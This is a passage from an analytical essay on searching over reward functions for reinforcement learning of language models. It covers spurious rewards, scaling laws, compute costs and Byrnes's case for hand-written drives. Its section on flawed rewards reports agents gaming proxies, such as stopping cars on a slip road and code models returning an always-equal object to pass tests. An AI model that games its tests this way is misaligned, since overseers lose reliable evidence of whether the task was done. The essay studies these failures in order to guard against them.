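Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by making each model begin its answer with a sentence about using Python. Accuracy rose by 15 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fell by 22 for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested a reward for boxed answers that was withheld from any answer containing Python. With that restriction, the reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it improved a version of OLMo2 that it had previously made worse. A search over these rewards would therefore choose the restriction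 for OLMo2 and reject it for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### How a random reward can train a model

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, so random rewards should raise a behaviour's probability as often as they lower it. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to clipping, which stops GRPO from changing a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round of updates.

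If clipping limits changes in a token's probability to 20% of its current value, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because its probability would exceed 1. Clipping therefore limits only its decreases. A token with a probability of 0.01 can hit the limit in both directions. Over many random updates, the common token tends to gain probability, which strengthens the model's existing habits. When the researchers turned clipping off, the reliable gain disappeared, and individual runs rose or fell by chance.

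Other researchers suspect that the test problems were in Qwen's pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results to this contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes how useless rewards could activate memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data believed to be absent from Qwen2.5-Math's training set, and attributes the effect to clipping and the spread of the model's choices. The explanations are compatible, since clipping could strengthen a memorised answer just as it strengthens a habit of writing code.

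The gains may also be smaller than the original scores suggest. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that many such studies test the untrained model in a way that understates its ability. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards* roughly estimates that correcting this would reduce the gain from random rewards to about 5 points and from rewarding correct answers to about 15. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

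Rewarding correct answers still ranked first on Qwen, so a search that included that reward would have picked the right one. The danger is greater when the search compares less obvious candidates, because useless rewards also score well on a model family that improves with almost any reward. A random reward makes a good control. If it does nearly as well as the winner, the proxy model is unsuitable for the search. Testing the best few rewards on a second model family is also useful and takes only a few more runs.

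### Moving to another task

A curve may be predictable on one task but not on another. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tests predictions at 10 to 100 times the compute used to fit them, a much larger extrapolation than Khatri and colleagues made. It argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary environments.

Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together. Both subjects followed predictable curves, but code improved more gradually, with a B of 1.09 compared with 2.05 for mathematics. A search that stops all runs after the same amount of training may therefore compare rewards when mathematics is near its ceiling but code is still well below its own. A reward that helps early in training would then look better on code than it is, because the search would have no evidence from the later stage.

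### Flaws that only stronger agents exploit

So far, the reward choices have mostly differed in how much they helped. A reward can also help in small runs and do harm in large ones, because a more capable agent finds a way to collect it without doing the task.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They trained policies that differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and measured both the flawed reward and the true objective (the task score). With five of the rewards, more capable agents achieved a lower task score, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

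In one traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars that join a motorway. The aim is to keep journeys short, but the flawed reward measures average speed. With small policies, the agent's cars merge and slow the other cars a little. Above a certain size, policies stop the agent's cars on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the motorway never slow down. Average speed goes up, but so does average journey time, because the stopped cars never arrive.

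A reward search ranks candidates by task score, so it would reject the speed reward if the policy trained on it stopped its cars. Small policies merge normally under that reward, so a search that used them might choose it. Checking whether reward and task score rise together would not reliably reveal the problem, because the two were strongly correlated in most of these cases.

More training can expose a flaw in the same way. In the Atari game, training on a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement first raised the task score and then lowered it. Four of the nine rewards did no such harm at any size tested, so a flawed reward does not always lead to exploitation. The experiments do not show how to tell in advance which flawed rewards will be exploited.

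Experiments with language models gave similar results. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing tests that had three loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. A search that stopped training at step 100 would have missed that fall. In these experiments, larger models also exploited the loopholes more.

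Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that R1-Zero, which had much more reinforcement learning than the related model DeepSeek-V3, exploited identical tasks more often. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the rates as 13.9% for R1-Zero and 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, but warns that comparing models does not isolate the effect of scale, because training, prompts and architecture can also differ.

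### Rewards that wear out gradually

Exploitation does not always start suddenly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied a gradual version in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their rewards were neural networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A "gold" reward model stood in for the person, so the researchers could measure the true score throughout training. In reinforcement learning, it followed

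> gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence between the two). The gold score rises, peaks and falls, even as the learned reward keeps rising. If α is three times β, the peak is at a distance of about 7.4 and the whole gain is gone by 20. Both numbers changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the decline was itself predictable.

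*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In its experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. Some flaws may therefore be worse in small runs, and a search based on them could reject a reward that would work well with a larger model.

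Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data. They prove that, in a simplified model, the true gain cannot exceed

> σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question, and σ is the spread of true scores. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimisation. With p = 1, increasing the comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the data limit by only about 24%. The general form of the law closely fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model provided the preferences.

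In a reward search, a learned reward can therefore be good enough for a short run but not for a long one. These laws do not directly cover rewards written as programs, whose loopholes an agent may exploit either fully or not at all.

### Why a smooth curve can miss an exploit

Khatri and colleagues' curves are compatible with the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found, because a fitted curve assumes that the policy keeps doing the task in roughly the same way as it improves. Results from policies that let cars merge don't show how a policy that stops the cars would score.

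Large runs also give the policy more chances to find a loophole in the reward. Suppose one attempt in a million finds one. A run of 500 updates with 768 attempts each makes 384,000 attempts, so it has about a 32% chance of finding the loophole at least once. Khatri and colleagues' longest run made at least 15 million attempts and would almost certainly find it. A more capable model might also find it more often than once in a million attempts.

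Once a policy finds an exploit, training can spread it quickly. If one of 16 attempts at a hard problem earns a reward of 1 through a loophole and the others earn 0, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 1 for a correct answer to a problem that the model solves half the time. The task score may show no sign of the exploit before it spreads.

Rewards from a search often add terms that the policy can satisfy without solving the problem. Ahmadi and colleagues' best single reward, for example, counts lines of reasoning, which a policy could pad. There was little sign of padding after 500 steps, but it might appear in a longer run or with a larger model. Khatri and colleagues' reward leaves little room for this kind of problem because it depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The best evidence for extrapolating from small runs to large ones therefore comes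 from a kind of reward that hardly needs a search.

A designer can reduce the risk by retraining agents with the top few rewards at an intermediate scale and checking their task scores. Beigi and colleagues' work suggests another check. They asked partly trained models whether and how a flawed test would accept a given wrong program. The models' answers showed growing knowledge of the loopholes before exploitation became common, and predicted which models would later exploit them. A designer could ask the same questions at the end of each inner run using very little compute, but would have to know which loopholes to ask about.

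## The price of reward search at frontier scale

A designer who could afford a full training run for every candidate reward would not need small runs to predict the results. Whether anyone can afford this depends on the cost of reinforcement learning for a large language model, which few developers publish.

### What reinforcement learning costs

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is one of the exceptions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, with 660 billion parameters each. R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, and R1 for about 80 hours on the same number. Preparing example answers took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $295,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

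The $2 figure is the typical cloud price given in *How far can reasoning models scale*, a May 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Epoch estimated that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, more than three times the cost calculated from the hours DeepSeek reported, so outside estimates can evidently be far off even for a well-documented model.

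Both models started from DeepSeek-V3, which had already learned from a huge amount of text. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3's full training, so the reinforcement learning added about 5% to that. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Epoch reports 140,000 H100-hours of reinforcement learning, less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain its original base model.

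Runs on small models are much cheaper. *Glasseek* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter search agent for 100 updates in 48 hours on 32 GPUs. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) used 750 GPU-hours to train a research agent and spent about $1,700 on the whole project. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) quotes 3,800 GPU-hours and about $4,500 for DeepScaleR, a reasoning model built on a DeepSeek model.

| Model | GPU-hours of reinforcement learning | Approximate cost |
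| --- | --- | --- |
| DEEPRUBRIC | 750 | under $1,700 |
| Glasseek | 1,536 | $3,000 at $2 an hour |
| DeepScaleR | 3,800 | $4,500 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $203,000 at $2 an hour |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 | $280,000 at $2 an hour |

Much less is known about closed models. OpenAI showed that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, a comparison that almost certainly covers reinforcement learning alone, but Epoch had no absolute figure for either model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on reinforcement learning was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to increase this spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. He did not say which models, if any, the two smaller figures described.

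The calculations below therefore use two run sizes. One is the size DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero. The other is an assumed cost of $100 million, just under the range Amodei expected. At $2 per GPU-hour, that pays for 50 million GPU-hours, or about 35,000 GPUs for 60 days.

### How much laboratories spend on experiments

Laboratories already spend most of their research compute on something other than the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the split for OpenAI and for two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The last column follows from their estimates:

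| Company and period | Research and development compute | Share for final runs | Other spending per $1 of final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The other spending covers experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. For OpenAI it also includes what Epoch AI calls derisking runs, which prepare for a final run. All these figures are uncertain. For example, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* cites reported figures for OpenAI's 2024 research compute that add up to only $4 billion. Experiments tend to leave GPUs idle more often than final runs, so their share of the arithmetic is probably smaller than their share of the money.

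Even so, the split gives a rough idea of what a laboratory could pay for. If reinforcement learning is 5% of a final run, as it was for DeepSeek, 80 full repetitions of that stage cost as much as four final runs. That is less than half of what OpenAI spent on everything else, but more than MiniMax spent on everything else. If reinforcement learning grows to 12% of the final run, 80 repetitions would use up all of OpenAI's other spending, leaving nothing for data or architecture experiments.

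Epoch expected reinforcement learning's share of training compute to grow quickly. If reinforcement learning compute kept rising tenfold every few months, it would catch up with total training compute, perhaps by May 2026, and both would then grow about fourfold a year. At a share of one half, repeating the reinforcement learning stage 80 times would use as much compute as 40 final training runs, which is more than any of the three companies could manage.

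According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, including compute for serving customers. That is roughly three times its 2025 budget. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will eventually give 35% of its compute to research experiments and 20% to training runs. A larger experiment budget helps a reward search only if the compute needed for final training runs grows more slowly than that budget.

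### How small an inner run has to be

Suppose a designer will spend b full runs on a search over N candidates with S seeds each. The largest share f of a full run that each inner run can use is

> f = b / (N × S)

For 80 candidates, the formula gives these limits:

| Search budget, full runs | Seeds | Inner run as a share of a full run | Increase from inner run to full run | GPU-hours per inner run at R1-Zero's size |
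| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25% | 80-fold | 1,267 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.42% | 240-fold | 422 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.125% | 800-fold | 127 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.042% | 2,400-fold | 42 |

The designer can divide the reduction in compute between a smaller model and shorter training. Epoch uses the rule of thumb that training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model a tenth the size, trained on an eighth of the tokens, therefore uses an eightieth of the compute. An 800-fold saving could come from a model a twentieth of the size trained on a fortieth of the tokens.

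At R1-Zero's size, a search budget of one full run gives each candidate slightly less GPU time than Glasseek's whole run. That is enough for a real training run, but it would end within the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues left out of their predictions. A budget of a tenth of a run gives each candidate 127 GPU-hours, enough for about eight of Glasseek's updates. Agents that solve shorter problems would complete more updates, but the benefit of a good reward would still have to be visible very early. The reward that performs best after 127 GPU-hours would then have to be the right choice for a run 800 times as large, whereas Khatri and colleagues tested their predictions on runs extended less than threefold.

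How large b should be depends on how much a better reward is worth. *DEEPRUBRIC*, which scores answers against detailed checklists, gives an idea of the possible gain. It reached results competitive with an earlier agent, DR Tulu, using 6.8 times fewer attempts. If a search found a reward with the same advantage, it could use up to 0.85 of a full run's compute, and the first final run would save enough compute to cover it. But people designed the procedure that produced the checklists, without any search over rewards, and a laboratory that has already tuned its reward by hand should expect a smaller gain.

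### Three ways to spend the compute

The designer could retrain the full model for each of the 80 candidates, test them in small runs and confirm a few in larger ones, or try them on copies of the model during the final run. The last option has two forms here, one with 30 agents that all train to the end and one with short-lived copies. Each total in the table includes the final model. The times assume that the designer has only the 35,000 GPUs of the $100 million run and can keep them all in use.

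| Design | Total compute, full runs | Cost at R1-Zero's size | Cost at $100 million per run | Elapsed time, $100 million run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full retraining, 80 candidates | 80 | $16 million | $8 billion | 13 years |
| Small runs, then four larger ones | 1.5 | $0.3 million | $150 million | 90 days |
| Population of 30 agents | 30 | $6 million | $3 billion | 5 years |
| Short branches within one run | 1.7 | $0.3 million | $170 million | 102 days |

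Retraining an agent for every candidate reward is expensive but possible at R1-Zero's size. It takes 8.1 million GPU-hours, about three times as much as training DeepSeek-V3. With 16 clusters like DeepSeek's, five rounds of 198 hours would take 41 days. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 would have been enough for 300 such searches. If each run cost $100 million, the same search would cost $8 billion, or 16% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. Sixteen times as many GPUs would cut its duration from 13 years to 300 days, by which time the base model might well be out of date. Adding more GPUs wouldn't shorten it further, because each round can't start until the previous one finishes.

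The design with small runs gives each of the 80 candidates 0.125% of a full run, which adds up to a tenth of a run. The best four then train for 10% of a full run each, which adds another 0.4 of a run. The 800-fold increase in compute per run is thus split into two steps, first 80-fold and then 10-fold. The search takes 30 days on the final run's cluster, and the final run takes another 60. Using three seeds for every small run would add only 0.2 of a run to the total, and would probably be worth the extra compute.

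Small runs can take longer than this suggests, because adding GPUs does not always shorten them. Each update has to wait for the longest answer to finish, and each of Glasseek's updates took about 29 minutes. Five rounds of 100 such updates would take about ten days, no matter how many candidates ran in parallel. That is short compared with a 60-day final run, but longer than all of R1-Zero's training.

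A population of 30, as in Capture the Flag, could finish training in 60 days with 30 times as many GPUs, but it would cost $3 billion, which is a lot for one model. A cheaper version trains a single model and branches at ten points. At each point, eight copies of the model train on different rewards for 1% of the run, and training continues from the best copy. The branches use 80% of the compute of one full run and the stretches between them use 90%, for a total of 1.7 runs. DERL-full is similar, but trains eight copies throughout.

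Branching tests every candidate on the real model, so the results don't have to carry over to a larger one. But each branch lasts only 1% of a run, which makes its effect hard to measure. If the whole run raises the pass rate by 30 percentage points, an average branch raises it by 0.3, while a test on 1,000 problems has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Reducing the error to 0.1 points would take around 250,000 attempts per branch, and scoring would then use a noticeable share of the compute. Giving all the branches the same problems would help somewhat. The method could still catch a reward that quickly does damage, but it would mostly choose among the good ones by luck. Like any greedy selection, it would also favor rewards that help in the short term.

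So the only designs that cost less than two full runs are those that judge a reward on very little training.

### Byrnes's argument for hand-written drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used the cost of repeated training as an argument in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), well before there were prices for reasoning models. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can keep building up its own understanding of the world. Byrnes thinks people will design such a system the way they design other machines, while some people expect an automated search to design it, much as evolution designed the brain.

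In one case Byrnes considers, a search runs a learning algorithm from scratch until it reaches the level of AGI, edits the algorithm, and starts again. He expects each run to take at least weeks or months, and would not be surprised by more than a year, because a human brain needs many years to learn a common-sense model of the world and the first versions of an AGI algorithm would barely work. With that long between edits, the search gets "only dozens of bits of information" in the time people have to develop a technology. That is enough to tune a few settings of an algorithm that people designed, but not to invent one. He also doubts that programmers would just wait, and thinks they would look at each result, form a hypothesis about what went wrong, and run small tests.

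In the essay, Byrnes applies this argument mainly to the learning algorithm. He expects programmers to write their own reward function, starting with whatever is easy and obvious and continuing by trial and error. His series on brain-like AGI gives the reward a larger role. *Two subsystems*, a post in that series which he revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which starts out knowing nothing, and a Steering Subsystem, which sends it rewards. Innate drives, such as curiosity or hunger, are the components of the reward function. Byrnes expects programmers to write most of an AGI's drives by hand, as they do for today's agents, and thinks an automated search might set their relative strengths.

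Picking the best of 16 candidate rewards gives a search at most 4 bits of information (log₂ 16). A Eureka-style search that does this in each of five rounds, building on the winner each time, gets at most 20 bits from its choices. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes guesses that a full description of a human's reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode. Even at ten bits a line, that is tens of thousands of bits, so a search that learned only which candidates won could not find such a function from scratch.

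### Does every candidate need the whole training?

The argument is weaker for current language models because a new reward doesn't require training from scratch. Pretraining doesn't use the kind of reward function a search would look for, so all the candidates can share one pretrained model. For DeepSeek, repeating only R1-Zero's reinforcement learning 80 times would cost $16 million, while repeating V3's training as well would cost about $460 million.

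Byrnes anticipated this. In another of his cases, programmers preserve what the system knows from one version to the next and only occasionally restart from scratch. He calls this perfectly plausible, but says it would still be tuning settings within a human design, because people have to design the part that stores the knowledge. His argument seems right against the view that evolution will do the design work, but it is weaker as a claim about rewards, because programmers can preserve knowledge without writing the reward by hand.

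Sharing the pretrained model saves a smaller fraction of the total compute as reinforcement learning takes up more of it. If reinforcement learning takes up half, sharing only halves the total. The saving is also limited because Byrnes has in mind a system whose drives are active from the start, as a child's are. What such a system learns depends on what its drives lead it to attend to, so a new set of drives tested on a system trained with the old ones would be as hard to judge fairly as a candidate reward with a warm start.

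Changing the reward during training has the same drawback and also risks greedy choices. It means a search doesn't have to wait for the end of a run, but in Capture the Flag, such changes only adjusted the sizes of 13 rewards that people had chosen.

### Can small tests stand in for whole runs?

The obvious way to reduce the compute is to make the inner training runs smaller, and laboratories already work this way. DeepSeek's researchers experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model first, and the results gave them the confidence to train one with 660 billion. Byrnes also expects small tests. He thinks of people running them, but his argument doesn't rule out having a program propose the tests and read the results.

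If small runs rank rewards correctly, the limit of dozens of bits no longer applies. The compute for one full run would cover 800 inner runs, each using 0.125% as much. But the evidence in the previous section that small runs rank rewards correctly is thin.

Some drives should be easier to test this way than others. Byrnes thinks an AGI would need a curiosity drive early in training, but that programmers could probably turn it off once the system has learned that seeking information is useful. A short run can show whether such a drive works. He contrasts curiosity with social instincts such as sympathy and guilt, which he doesn't consider necessary for intelligence. Their effects on a capable system might not appear in a small one, or might look quite different.

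For drives of this second kind, the search also lacks a task score. *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, also by Byrnes, asks what reward function would make an AGI intrinsically care about people's welfare. A search can only select for what it measures, and good behavior during a test doesn't show whether a system cares about anyone. No amount of compute for inner runs solves this, so it seems safer to predict that rewards for these drives will be written by hand. Byrnes adds that a search fails, however many rewards it tries, if every reward it can express leads to a callous system.

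### Tuning a few weights

Byrnes accepts that a search might tune the strengths of hand-written drives, so he and the defenders of search mostly agree on this point. Specifying six weights with four possible values each takes 12 bits, which is within his limit.

Google's navigation search used up to 1,000 runs to set a handful of reward weights. At $100 million each, 1,000 runs would cost $100 billion, twice OpenAI's commitment for 2026. At frontier scale, developers therefore have to set even a few weights using small runs or adjust them during training.

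Language models weaken the claim that rewards will be hand-written more than they weaken the argument that reward search takes too much compute. Most of the information in Eureka's winning rewards came from GPT-4, and the training runs supplied only the last few bits. A future laboratory could therefore do very little searching and still get drives that no one wrote by hand. The 2021 essay doesn't cover this possibility, which matters for Byrnes's wider view because a person who reviews a model's reward understands it much less well than a person who wrote it.

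### Falling prices

Cheaper computing lowers the price of a search and of a full run by the same factor, so b/N doesn't change. It makes search affordable only if laboratories keep the full run at its old size, which they haven't done so far. Byrnes expects researchers to keep using any extra compute for larger models and better training before they use it for wider searches.

The figures here don't show a fall in rental prices either. Epoch's typical price in May 2025 was $2 per GPU-hour, and *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* lists $2.49 for an H100 at one provider in April 2026. Two prices for different chips are weak evidence of a trend, and newer chips do more work per hour. Growth in supply is also limited. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year and argues that a faster build-out would require dramatic economic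 changes.

Growth in training compute makes it feasible to run the search on models the size of those at the frontier a few years ago. If frontier training compute grows fourfold each year, it grows 80-fold in just over three years, so one current frontier run would use as much compute as 80 full runs at the frontier size of three years earlier. At R1-Zero's size, 80 full runs already cost $16 million. Because the search would use no shortened runs, the only doubt about the winning reward would be whether it still works for a model trained with 80 times the compute.
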